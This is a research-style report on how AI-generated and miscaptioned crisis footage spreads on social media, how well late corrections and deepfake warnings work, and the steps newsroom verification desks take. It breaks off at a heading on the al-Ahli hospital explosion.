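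Large accounts cause many of these surges. Suppose a small account posts a clip that will eventually get 1,000 views, and five hours later an account with a huge following posts a copy that will get a million. Both posts have a half-life of two hours, and a correction appears on both an hour after the copy is posted. By then the first post has had 87.5% of its views, but only 29% of the combined audience has seen the clip, because nearly all of that audience belongs to the copy. It can therefore be well worth correcting a clip that seems to have stopped spreading.

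Some videos gain views in several surges. Sargsyan and colleagues identified a "stepped" pattern, in which views jump and then level off, and suggested that it could come from a developing story or from bots inflating the count. Pfeffer and colleagues found that views rose by more than half between the first day and the third for 5.5% of the tweets they revisited. Corrections may contribute to late surges, since *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found signs that late notes may draw attention to stale posts.

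When someone re-uploads a false clip, the wait for a correction starts again. In August 2026 Lead Stories checked a video on X of a sobbing young man, supposedly a Ukrainian conscript on his way to the front. The video was AI-generated and had been online since 2025. A month later the British fact-checking charity Full Fact examined a compilation that included a similar clip, possibly the same one, in *Video compilation includes fake video of crying Ukrainian soldier shared on Facebook* (2026). People who see one copy don't see a note attached to another, so the half-life of any single post is a poor guide to how many people will see such a clip uncorrected.

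### Why false clips come early

On July 29, 2025, an earthquake off Russia's far eastern coast triggered tsunami alerts around the Pacific. Within minutes, according to Beaty, AI-generated videos of giant waves had spread across social media, including some that looked as if they had been filmed through airplane windows. Many had millions of views before moderators or fact-checkers could respond.

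Anyone with a text prompt can make a fake video of a tsunami in a few minutes, without waiting for a real one or being there to film it. Ian Weber had his fake picture of Maduro on X within 20 minutes of Trump's announcement. False footage could spread this early before AI, because an old clip is even quicker to post than a new fake. 404 Media (2026) reported that people had shared the same three clips from the video game *Arma 3* at the start of every new conflict for a decade. But AI can match the news more closely. Someone looking for old footage has to find a bridge that resembles the one in the news, while an image generator can produce that particular bridge with damage that matches the caption.

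Early clips also face little competition when reliable information is scarce. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) reported that commercial satellite companies restricted their images of the region during the Iran war. Meanwhile, a Tehran Times post with almost a million views showed AI-generated satellite pictures of an American radar in Qatar that Iranian drones had supposedly destroyed. Fresh satellite images are an obvious way to refute such a claim, so the restrictions left room for fakes and slowed the people checking them.

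X pays eligible users a share of revenue based on the views or engagement their posts attract. 404 Media described a video, shared thousands of times, of missiles landing near the Dome of the Rock in Jerusalem. The video had a Community Note, but the account that posted it was still eligible for payment. Days into the war, X announced that it would suspend users from revenue sharing for posting unlabeled AI-generated videos of armed conflict.

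Users have a strong incentive to post first even if nobody sets out to deceive. A user who spends three hours checking a clip will publish it after much of the demand has gone and many others have posted it. A user who posts immediately gets the early views and keeps them even if the clip is later corrected. If payment is proportional to views, a clip whose viewing rate halves every two hours has earned 87.5% of its eventual total after six hours.

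It's unclear how much a typical fake earns, and money can't explain all of them. Weber said he was running an experiment. The Tehran Times had political reasons to show a destroyed American radar. Cutting off payments would probably do more to stop opportunists than to stop Weber or the Tehran Times.

### Does false news spread faster than true news?

The best-known evidence that false news spreads faster than true news is an MIT study, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). It traced about 126,000 cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, each an unbroken chain of retweets from a single original tweet. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a falsehood, even after the researchers allowed for the original poster's followers, activity and account age. Bots spread true and false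 stories at about the same rate, so the difference came from people.

False stories also contained more information that users had not recently seen than true ones did, and drew more replies expressing surprise and disgust. Novelty is a plausible reason they were retweeted more, though Vosoughi and colleagues did not claim that it caused the retweets. False political news spread faster and further than false news about terrorism or natural disasters, the two categories closest to this report's subject.

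The study covers only stories that at least one of six fact-checking sites had investigated, and the researchers found the cascades through English-language replies that linked to those sites. Its true stories are therefore claims that somebody had found doubtful enough to check, unlike most accurate news. The data also end years before people could generate a convincing video from a prompt. A later reanalysis by Juul and colleagues (2021), which *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) quotes, concluded that true and false news spread by quite similar mechanisms and differ mainly in that people pass on false stories more readily.

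Beaty cites the study to support the claim that falsehoods spread faster than corrections, but the study didn't test that claim. It compared false stories with other stories that were true, not with their own corrections. A simpler disadvantage of corrections is that they start hours later.

### How much false crisis footage is synthetic?

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the largest recent count and covers posts on all kinds of subjects. It includes about 152,000 pairs of posts and proposed Community Notes, dated January 2021 to January 2026, that flagged an image or video as misleading. Keyword searches and an AI model sorted the posts into three categories, and manual checks of a sample matched the labels in 87% to 95% of cases.

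| Category | Videos | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Real but miscaptioned | 75.6% | 60.2% |
| AI-generated | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Edited | 9.3% | 23.3% |

"Miscaptioned" is a broader category than "recycled" because it can include real footage of the current event with a misleading description. The figures also average over five years in which AI-generated content rose, fastest in recent video, so the share at the end of the period must have been higher than 12.8%. The data stop just before the Iran war.

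For the war itself, the most useful analysis comes from Brookings, a Washington think tank. It searched the text of Community Notes for terms such as "deepfake", "AI-generated" and the names of AI models, and found at least one of them in more than 5,000 notes written since the war began. Such notes had made up about 7% to 8% of all notes on X for two months, up from 1.5% around the 2024 US election. The rise started before the war, with surges after the Bondi Beach terrorist attack in Australia and violence connected with immigration enforcement in Minnesota.

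The 8% figure is not the share of false war footage that was synthetic, because the total includes notes about written claims and about subjects unrelated to Iran. Some of the search terms are also very loose, such as "bot" and "palm" (the name of an old Google model). Brookings warns that a note mentioning AI may be mistaken, because people also dismiss real footage as fake. But the search also misses notes that expose a fake without using any of the terms. Chrysidis and colleagues found no explicit reference to AI in 47% of the notes on AI-generated videos. The true share of synthetic clips among false war videos could easily be well above 8%.

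Both analyses leave out posts for which nobody wrote a note, and it's hard to say which kind of footage this favors. Obvious flaws may make AI-generated clips easier to identify, but in the data from Chrysidis and colleagues, the median time to a first note was longer for these clips (11.3 hours) than for miscaptioned videos (9.1 hours).

Professional fact-checkers report higher shares. AI-generated content makes up nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checks (*What's the harm?*, 2026). In the European network, EDMO (2026) counted 1,605 articles in December 2025, of which 252 (just under 16%) were on AI-made or AI-altered content, a record at the time. The share hasn't climbed steadily, since EDMO recorded a drop in May 2026 before the rise around the World Cup. These counts include celebrity fakes and scams as well as emergencies.

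Not every synthetic item is dangerous. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, assessed 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that people in Britain had seen tens of millions of times, and judged that 66 had little or no potential for specific harmful consequences. The sample was not exhaustive, so the proportion may not hold for crisis footage.

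All of these figures count posts, notes or articles, but the synthetic share of what people watch is probably higher. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) studied 82,076 posts with notes that raters had found helpful, from January 2023 to January 2025. Only 7.3% involved AI-generated content, but those posts were more likely to go viral, despite coming more often from small accounts. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common among the 1% of posts with the most interactions each month as in the whole sample. Applied to the five-year average, that ratio means roughly 16% of the most viral misleading videos were synthetic, while nearly three quarters were still real footage with a false caption.

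## Does a late correction undo what people came to believe?

A correction that arrives after footage has received most of its views can still reach some of the people who saw it, but it may not fully change their minds. People can understand and accept a correction and still reason from the false claim. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

In the invented chemical plant case, suppose someone saw the AI-generated clip of the exploding tank and later read that it was fake. She would tell a friend that no tank exploded, but if the friend asked how dangerous the smoke is, or whether the owners were careless, she might still answer as if there had been an explosion.

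One explanation is that people build a mental model of an event, and a correction leaves a gap in it. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap as uncomfortable enough that people fill it with whatever information they have, accurate or not. Corrections therefore work better when they include an alternative account, as *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) notes, citing earlier research. For example, "a pipe caught fire and the tanks are intact" explains the smoke that "the clip is fake" leaves unexplained. People also seem to store both the claim and its correction, and the correction fades. Repetition makes a claim feel truer, and viral clips are repeated often.

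### Warnings on AI-generated videos

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people can ignore a video they know to be fake. In the second of their three experiments, 275 Americans watched a one-minute video of a fictional local official who appeared to admit taking a bribe. Some saw an actor's real performance, and others saw a deepfake with a different actor's face. Before watching, each person got either no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. Everyone rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The control group's average was −0.29.

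| Warning before the video | Guilt rating after the deepfake | Guilt rating after the real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General reminder | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific warning | 0.62 | 1.29 |

A perfect warning would have lowered the rating for the deepfake to the control group's −0.29. The specific warning lowered it about 63% of the way. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so the percentage is rough.

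The first experiment had 175 participants and compared only the control video with a deepfake that carried a specific warning. Guilt ratings were 0.96 standard deviations higher after the deepfake. Of the 75 people who saw the deepfake, 52 said they believed it was fake, but 28 of them still used it to conclude the official was guilty. The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating a burger. Half of the people who accepted the warning still relied on the confession.

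Some of this may have a fairly innocent explanation. The official was fictional and participants had almost nothing except the video to go on, so they may have treated it as part of the story, much as filmgoers decide that a character is guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out.

Spearing and colleagues gave people more context in two experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. People read a briefing about a hit-and-run, and most then watched an AI-generated witness accuse a local politician. A specific warning made the politician seem less guilty, but still guiltier than he seemed to people who had only read the briefing. Even a warning and a voiceover about the witness's fraud convictions together removed only about half of the video's effect. However, the warning described the content as "likely to be false", so some remaining suspicion was not clearly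 a mistake. A fire service that has inspected the tanks can issue a much firmer correction.

### Does it matter when the correction arrives?

Those warnings all came before the video, but a fact-check usually comes afterwards. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues compared the two timings in *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021). Their 2,683 participants rated 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, some just after it, and some not at all. A week later, they all rated the same headlines without tags.

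Tags shown after the headline reduced misclassification by 25.3%, and tags shown alongside it by 8.6%. Tags shown beforehand increased misclassification by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced it by 5.7% in the other. Brashier and colleagues think a tag works as feedback once a reader has made a judgment, and that people remember feedback well.

This is encouraging for late corrections, but less so than the overall figures suggest. Much of the advantage of tagging afterwards came from true headlines tagged "true". For false headlines alone, tags shown afterwards were not significantly better than tags shown alongside. The later tags also appeared seconds after the headlines, not six hours after. Brashier and colleagues suggest that a longer delay might even help, because delayed feedback sometimes improves learning, but they didn't test one.

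*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study led by Michael Hameleers that followed people for a week after they watched political videos. More than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands saw either a genuine speech or a deepfake. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi appeared to sympathize with the Capitol rioters. Most viewers found the deepfakes hard to believe but thought less of the politicians anyway. An immediate fact-check reduced belief further but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week.

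The half-life data show that the first hours account for much of the audience, but that doesn't mean an impression formed in the first hour is harder to correct than one formed the next day. To test this, researchers would have to vary the delay by hours, which neither team did. The fading that Hameleers's team observed also gives the idea little support.

The answer also depends on what the correction is supposed to undo. The warning experiments measured first impressions, within minutes. Brashier's and Hameleers's teams came closer to measuring lasting belief, but a week is a short time. None of these researchers studied actions that people can't take back. Traders sold shares over the fake Pentagon explosion, and a later correction could have changed their beliefs completely without returning their money. Such irreversible harm is the best reason to want faster verification, though the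 evidence for it comes from individual cases rather than experiments.

These experiments differ from an emergency in a more basic way. Researchers showed everyone the false content and made sure the correction reached the people meant to see it. The warning from Spearing and colleagues stayed on screen by itself for at least five seconds. On a social network, someone who watched the clip at 10 a.m. may never return to the post and so may miss a correction added later.

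As a rough calculation, suppose a clip's half-life is two hours, a correction removes 60% of its influence on anyone who sees both, and a fifth of the early viewers later come across the correction. If the correction appears after six hours, 82% of the clip's total influence remains. A perfectly convincing correction at six hours would lower that to 70%, while the imperfect one at 20 minutes would lower it to 45%. Persuasiveness would matter more than speed only if over half of the early viewers eventually saw the correction, which seems optimistic.

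### AI labels and the claims they leave alone

An "AI-generated" label describes how an image was made, but readers may take it as a judgment on whether the accompanying claim is true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker et al., 2026) tested this with 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each person judged 24 simulated social media posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. One group saw no labels, one saw every AI-generated image labeled, and one saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

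Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI-generated images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones, so overall they were very slightly worse at telling true from false.

Participants knew they had to identify false claims, which probably made them more suspicious than people scrolling through a feed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also had to write the true captions for AI-generated images themselves, because they couldn't find enough real examples. But the effect on human-made images is worrying for breaking news, because most of the misleading videos that Chrysidis and colleagues counted were real footage with a false caption. A label that helps a little with synthetic clips but makes falsely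 captioned real footage more believable could easily do more harm than good.

### When warnings make people doubt real footage

The general reminder in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment also reduced the influence of the real video. The guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.49 (0.60 standard deviations), although viewers were no more inclined to call the video a deepfake. They seem to have given the video less weight without deciding that anything was wrong with it.

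Relative to the control group, the reminder removed about 58% of the deepfake's effect and 28% of the real video's. Its net effect on viewers depends on how much of the footage is fake. If five clips in every hundred are fake, the reminder removes about three clips' worth of false influence and 27 clips' worth of justified influence. (The difference between 58% and 28% could also be due to chance, in which case the net effect is worse.) Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings about deepfakes, which seems right for most news.

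A specific warning can also do damage if the video is genuine. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that the real confession was a deepfake, many believed them, and the average rating moved from near "impossible to say" to "maybe" a deepfake. The same false warning had no significant effect in the experiment with the influencer. Still, a newsroom that hastily calls footage fake risks discrediting genuine evidence.

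News coverage of AI may have a similar effect to a general warning. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, showed some of their 897 Canadian participants explainer videos about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. These participants then called more news items false but were no better at telling false items from true ones. The videos contained no advice on spotting fakes, so the result is weak evidence about training that does.

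Practice with a chatbot didn't build lasting skill either. Rani and colleagues had 67 people discuss pairs of headlines and images with an AI system over a month. Their accuracy rose by 21% while they had its help. Without help, their accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start, mostly because they got worse at spotting fakes. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few participants, but there was no sign that correcting one fake prepared people for the next.

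Correct labels don't remove suspicion. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked participants who had used a labeling system that made no errors whether they had noticed any mistakes. About 67% thought some AI-generated images had gone unlabeled, and 49% thought some human-made images had been labeled by mistake, though the questions were rather leading.

In an emergency, doubting real footage could be as dangerous as believing a fake. Someone who dismisses a genuine video of floodwater may stay at home when they should leave. None of these experiments measured that kind of decision, so they don't show which error does more harm.

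### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of passing off real footage as fake. The liar only needs to raise doubt about the footage, not produce a fake or prove that one exists.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician who was no longer active. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story false. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and another blamed political opponents.

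When used against written reports, these lies increased support for the politician compared with silence, by 0.17 standard deviations for the appeal to uncertainty and 0.21 for the attack on opponents. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. The lies did not generally reduce trust in the media, and in another experiment a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain in support.

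Schiff and colleagues found that falsely calling a real video fake brought no significant benefit in three of four tests. The exception was an attack on opponents in November 2022, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Two of the three failures date from February 2021, when 22% of participants had never heard of deepfakes. That share had fallen to 8% by November 2022, but the appeal to uncertainty failed then too. Today's video generators didn't exist at either date, so calling a real video fake may well be more plausible now.

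A newer experiment, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), did find a liar’s dividend for video. In early 2024, the researchers showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words, with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologized. People who read the lie were also more likely to think the clip had been manipulated.

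These results conflict less than they appear to. Schiff and colleagues compared lying about a video with saying nothing, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology that amounted to admitting to being drunk at work. Some of the gap must be a penalty for confessing. In an exploratory analysis, Grohmann and colleagues estimated that only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point advantage came from greater doubt about the video. Familiarity may explain some of the rest, since many of the American participants were somewhat familiar with the clips they saw, while the German sample mostly didn't know the politicians.

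A case from Sudan suggests that dismissing a real recording as fake can fail badly. In 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated, though investigations found it authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examined 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's post and found that 91.4% expressed distrust and only 1.9% believed him. Many commenters argued that AI could not have produced the inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but gets weaker as generators improve. People who comment on a politician's post are also not a representative sample of the public.

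### Do fakes only persuade people who already agree?

Skeptics doubt that fake footage changes many minds. As Schiff and colleagues summarize this "minimal effects" view, false news is a small part of what people consume, reaches mostly strong partisans, and competes with many other sources of information. A viewer who already thinks a government is murderous learns little from a fake video of its soldiers killing civilians. On this view, fakes are popular because people already agree with them, so correcting them sooner would change very little.

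Mohamed's other Sudanese case partly supports the skeptics. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief apparently discussing attacks on civilians. Of 106 popular comments, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trust. Few of the distrustful comments mentioned AI, and many more attacked the presenter's motives. But Mohamed counted distrust of any part of the post, so the 82.1% includes people who accepted the recording and argued that the army was justified. More than 9.4% of the commenters were therefore fooled, even if their opinion of the army didn't change.

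Video may also be no more persuasive than other formats. The publishers' trade body Digital Content Next describes an experiment with 5,750 people in which deepfake videos of Senator Elizabeth Warren were about as persuasive as fake audio or text. This is a good argument against treating synthetic video as a unique threat, but it could still do plenty of harm, as a false headline can.

The experiment by Hameleers's team is harder to reconcile with the skeptical view. The deepfakes lowered opinions of the politicians most among their own supporters, since people who already disliked them had little respect to lose. But the fake Pelosi video did not make Americans more sympathetic to the riot, so the skeptical view may hold for political convictions but not for opinions of particular people.

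Emergencies also raise questions on which most people have no prior opinion. Political loyalty may influence whether someone believes a video of cheering crowds in Caracas, but it doesn't help them decide whether a bridge in Lancaster has lost part of its wall. Someone whose general view is right can still act on a false detail. Residents who already think a chemical plant is unsafe may flee from an explosion that never happened and block the road for the fire engines.

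## What do newsrooms do in the first hours, and which steps take longest?

Before a newsroom uses an eyewitness video, it has to work out who filmed it, where and when. Storyful, which verifies social media footage for other newsrooms, checks all three for every clip, Pachal reports in *Can you trust that clip?*. The work takes a lot of people and yields very little footage. Reuters (2026) described a team that sorts through hundreds of photos and videos a day and may publish a dozen. BBC Verify has roughly 60 reporters, according to Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers*, while the visual verification team at CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, has a core of six to eight.

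Checking one clip can take a few minutes or several hours, according to Review of Journalism's *Newsroom Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*, which describes work at CBC and the Associated Press. None of these accounts gives a time for each step. The slowest steps are probably those that depend on other people, because a stranger may take hours to answer a message, while a journalist can search an archive immediately.

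### One clip at the verification desk

In the invented fire at the chemical plant, workers posted the first real pictures at 09:05. Suppose that at 09:30 a verification desk finds a 40-second video of black smoke over storage tanks, posted by an account nobody on the desk knows. The video is genuine, but the desk can't assume that.

The desk starts by looking for the earliest upload. A guide from GIJN, the Global Investigative Journalism Network, recommends searching for place names and abbreviations and using date filters to find the oldest result. The first person to post the video is the most likely to have filmed it, though they may have copied it from a private chat. The search gets harder as time passes. In June 2025 the European broadcasters' network, in Eurovision News Spotlight's *On the digital frontlines of the Iran-Israel war*, described a "golden window" of about 30 minutes before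 old videos with new captions swamp the real ones, and warned that it was shrinking rapidly. The 30-minute figure is a rule of thumb from experience, not a measurement. By that rule, the desk in the example has about five minutes left.

Next, the newsroom runs stills from the video through a reverse image search. A copy from before the fire would prove that the clip is recycled. If the search finds no copy, the clip may still be old, because search engines don't index everything and someone may have filmed an earlier event without posting it until now.

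Contacting the uploader can provide much stronger evidence. Reuters tries to confirm the identity of the person who filmed a video and to interview them. Storyful insists on receiving the raw file, which may contain metadata giving the time, place and device. Most social networks strip this information from the copies they display. Another guide from GIJN, based on Bellingcat's methods, warns that some videos may be nearly impossible to verify without the original file.

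A worker who filmed smoke may be slow to answer a newsroom because they are driving away from it or have 200 messages from journalists. An internet shutdown can prevent any reply, and adding staff to the verification desk does not shorten that wait. GIJN's *How BBC Experts Confirmed Hundreds Killed in Iran’s Protest Crackdown* describes how thousands of accounts that had been sharing scenes from Tehran went silent when Iran cut its internet connection on January 8, 2026, after 12 days of protests.

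While the desk waits, it can geolocate the video from the tanks, chimney and road. This works well outdoors but poorly indoors. David Michael Lamb of CBC's team described a video that supposedly showed North Korean soldiers in Russian uniforms. The picture was poor, the language sounded like it might be Korean, and it was all filmed inside a nondescript building. CBC thought the claim was probably true but never found enough evidence to publish the video.

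Geolocation also proves less than it used to. When the buildings in a video matched a real street, a checker could once assume that somebody had filmed there and move on to the date. But Reuters points out that people now use AI tools to alter photographs of real places. The fake picture of Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster showed the right bridge, so geolocation alone would have supported it.

The desk checks the shadows and the weather to work out when the video was filmed. If a six-meter lamppost casts a six-meter shadow, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. The sun reaches that height once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the shadow's direction shows which. The calculation gives a time of day if the date is known, but it is poor evidence for the date itself, because the sun takes almost the same path across the sky on April 20 and August 22, and repeats it every year. Weather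 records can eliminate many of the remaining dates. Neither method is much use for a close-up filmed at night. The BBC uses both, according to GoTranscript's *BBC Explains How It Verifies Viral News Videos*.

Other people's footage is often the best check on the date. If videos from three workers who don't know each other show the same smoke from different sides, a faker would have had to make all three consistent. Melissa Goldin, a verification reporter at AP, looks for several angles for this reason, although AI is getting better at producing them. Satellite images are harder to fake convincingly if they come straight from the operator, but the satellite has to pass over, the sky has to be clear, and the company has to release the picture. During the Iran war, some companies withheld images.

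Reuters also runs each picture and video through several AI detectors. It treats the results as clues because the team sometimes can't draw a firm conclusion from them.

### Publish, hold or label

News desks rarely reach a simple verdict of "true" or "false". According to WITNESS's *The Verification Process*, Storyful has used three labels: Checking, Corroborated and Confirmed. The Tow Center's *Amateur Footage*, an older study of how broadcasters use such material, reports that Storyful has also rated source, date and location separately, and that AP has verified the uploader separately from the events in the video. An editor might know where a video was filmed but not who filmed it.

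Some editors have argued for publishing footage with a warning that it isn't fully verified, but the argument is much weaker now that the footage may be AI-generated. One journalist told the Tow Center that the practice was justifiable for videos of barrel bombings in Syria, since the newsroom knew that such bombings were happening all over the country. That was reasonable when the main risk was getting the wrong town or the wrong week. But when a disaster is well documented, an AI-generated video of it also looks plausible. CBC had to issue corrections after it broadcast AI-generated aerial footage of a real storm, Hurricane Melissa, in October 2025.

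Holding a clip back protects the newsroom's own viewers, but not people who see it elsewhere. If Reuters sorts through hundreds of items and publishes a dozen, most of what it rejects or can't confirm presumably never gets a public verdict. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) notes that fact-checkers don't publish the results of every investigation either. A desk may decide within ten minutes that the exploding tank is fake and then not use it. The verification lag would still continue, because it ends only when a verdict is published.

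### Why one match can expose an old clip but not a new fake

On June 17, 2025, a TikTok video claimed to show Iran's largest ever attack on Israel. Maria Flannery of Eurovision News Spotlight searched for stills from it and found mostly recent copies. She also found a near match on a CNN page about the 2003 Iraq War, but the page's video player didn't work. She then searched archives by hand and found the source, the British news producer ITN's recording of the bombing of Baghdad. The buildings and lighting matched. Somebody had apparently added the sound of shocked onlookers to the TikTok video to make it more convincing.

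After that match, nobody had to work out which part of Israel the video might show or whether the explosions looked like Iranian missiles. France 24 settled another case the same way. It found that a video of the Israeli politicians Itamar Ben Gvir and Omer Bar-Lev, supposedly arguing after Iran's strikes, was already on an Israeli broadcaster's X account in March 2022.

A newly generated scene has no original event or archive recording to compare it with, so a checker has to look for errors and decide how many are enough to call it fake. When the German broadcaster BR24 examined a video of wrecked aircraft at an Israeli airport, its journalists noticed passenger windows floating where the fuselage had holes, and an ambulance that drove through the frame twice in the same position. These errors are convincing evidence, but better software would have avoided both. GIJN's *AI Detection Reporting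 Guide* describes an experienced fact-checker who declared an AI-generated image authentic because a hand in it had five fingers.

| Check | Recycled clip | New synthetic clip |
|---|---|---|
| Search for earlier copies | One match can settle it | Usually finds nothing older than the event |
| Contact with the uploader | Uploader probably has no original file | Uploader may supply a file that AI generated |
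| Geolocation | Exposes the wrong place, but not the wrong year | Can succeed if the fake started from a real photograph |
| Weather and shadows | Often expose the wrong date | May expose a careless fake |
| Other witnesses' footage | Shows a different scene | Shows a different scene, if any witnesses were there |

People also recycle synthetic clips, so the distinction isn't absolute. After the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on the night of June 21–22, 2025, people shared a video as footage of the aftermath. Derek Bowler of Eurovision News Spotlight found a copy from June 18 that its creator had described as an "ai video". The fake was as easy to expose as the Baghdad recording because someone had posted it before the event.

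Checkers can also spot fakes made from old photographs when details don't fit the date of the event. An AI-generated video of an Israeli strike on Tehran's Evin Prison was supposed to show summer, but its shrubs had no leaves, and GIJN traced it to a photograph from 2023. Checkers have the most trouble with fakes made within minutes of the event, either from scratch or from a recent photograph.

GIJN's guide suggests spending 30 seconds on checks for breaking news, five minutes for ordinary stories, and longer when the stakes are high. These are recommended limits, not measurements of how long a correct verdict takes. One 30-second check is whether a disaster victim's hair looks too perfect, which might justify holding a picture back but is not enough to call it fake. The guide's author also made a fake political scandal, with news anchors and protest footage, in 28 minutes for eight dollars.

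Newsrooms have responded by relying more on sources. Lamb said that visual clues are getting harder to find, so his team puts more effort into finding and contacting whoever filmed a video. This is sensible, but it replaces a check a journalist can do alone in minutes with one that depends on someone else's reply. Better fakes may therefore delay genuine videos too, because the desk can no longer accept them on appearance.

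### What researchers have timed

The best evidence on timing is fairly old. In the study by Zubiaga and colleagues, often known by its project name, PHEME, the median time to resolve a rumor was about two hours for true rumors and over 14 for false ones, though individual rumors varied widely. People resolved most true rumors within five hours. Many false ones were still unresolved after ten, and those that people eventually resolved often took 15 to 20 hours.

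The researchers found these rumors by collecting tweets about each event and selecting those with many retweets. The minimum was as high as 100 retweets for the largest stories. Journalists marked the rumors only after the facts were clear. Four of the nine events were not emergencies (one was a supposed secret concert by Prince), but they supplied only 28 of the 330 threads in the main analysis, so the results mostly describe shootings, a siege, a plane crash and unrest.

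True rumors may be quicker to resolve because someone usually knows the answer and has a reason to announce it. Police who have arrested a gunman can confirm it right away, but they have to search the building before they can deny a rumor about a second one. Even two hours was slow, since retweets of unresolved rumors came mostly in the first few minutes and faded in under 20 minutes.

Zubiaga and colleagues also found that news organizations tended to sound certain and cite evidence, but often posted unverified information that started false rumors.

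The 13-hour lag in *Hoaxy* comes from a much larger dataset but is a less direct measurement, because it depends on when people tweeted links to fact-checks. A fact-check could have been published within an hour but not tweeted until that evening. Between October 2015 and January 2016, the researchers' software collected about 1.29 million tweets linking to 71 fake news sites and 155,000 linking to six fact-checking sites. They smoothed each series over 24 hours to remove the daily cycle of Twitter use before comparing the two, and they describe the typical lag as 10 to 20 hours. *Hoaxy* also cites a quick correction from Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when false reports that the New York Stock Exchange had flooded lasted less than an hour.

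Wack and colleagues found that the first fact-check of election rumors in 2022 took much longer, with a median of four days. It took more than a week for 32% of the fact-checked rumors. The median fact-check came three days after the rumor's peak on Twitter, so most of these rumors were already fading by themselves. Rumors that spread widely in their first 24 hours were not much more likely than others to get a fact-check.

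These three results don't show that fact-checking slowed from hours to days between 2014 and 2022. A tweet from a police force could settle a rumor in the PHEME data, while Wack and colleagues counted only published articles that used the term "fact-check". Checking a claim about voting machines is also different from checking a report of gunfire. All three datasets predate realistic AI-generated video, so none can show how much longer a synthetic clip takes to verify.

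### How much time can newsrooms save by working together?

Suppose searching for earlier copies of the chemical plant video takes 30 minutes, geolocating it takes 60, dating it takes 40, and the uploader takes 90 to reply. A journalist who messages the uploader first and does everything else while waiting needs 130 minutes. Three journalists who divide the work finish their parts within an hour but still wait for the reply, so the total is 90 minutes. A fourth journalist would save time only if they knew the uploader and could get a faster reply.

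The times are invented, but sharing should help most when a case needs several skills at once, as the school in Minab did. To locate it, members of the European broadcasters' network had to interpret satellite imagery and read signs in Farsi, and few newsrooms have people for both tasks at work on a Saturday. EBU Spotlight credits the collaboration with making the geolocation possible, but gives no clock times and little detail on who did what, so it's hard to say how many hours it saved. The members might not have located the school at all if they had worked separately.

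Cooperation can also keep newsrooms from repeating each other's work. Deutsche Welle, another member of the network, found footage of the 2003 bombing of Baghdad in a different TikTok video, which supposedly showed Iran. Once one newsroom has identified a recording, the next should need only a minute to recognize it, if both can search the same archive of debunked clips. Wack and colleagues found 164 fact-checks for 63 election rumors, an average of 2.6 each, while 72 rumors had none. They attribute the duplication partly to competition for readers. Some repetition is useful, since a second newsroom may catch a mistake or publish in another language, but a third article on the same rumor is probably worth less than a first article on an unchecked one.

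Sharing a conclusion is riskier for newsrooms than sharing verification work. If ten newsrooms repeat one official's claim, readers may think it has ten sources. This happened in October 2023, after an explosion at a hospital in Gaza.

### The al-Ahli hospital explosion

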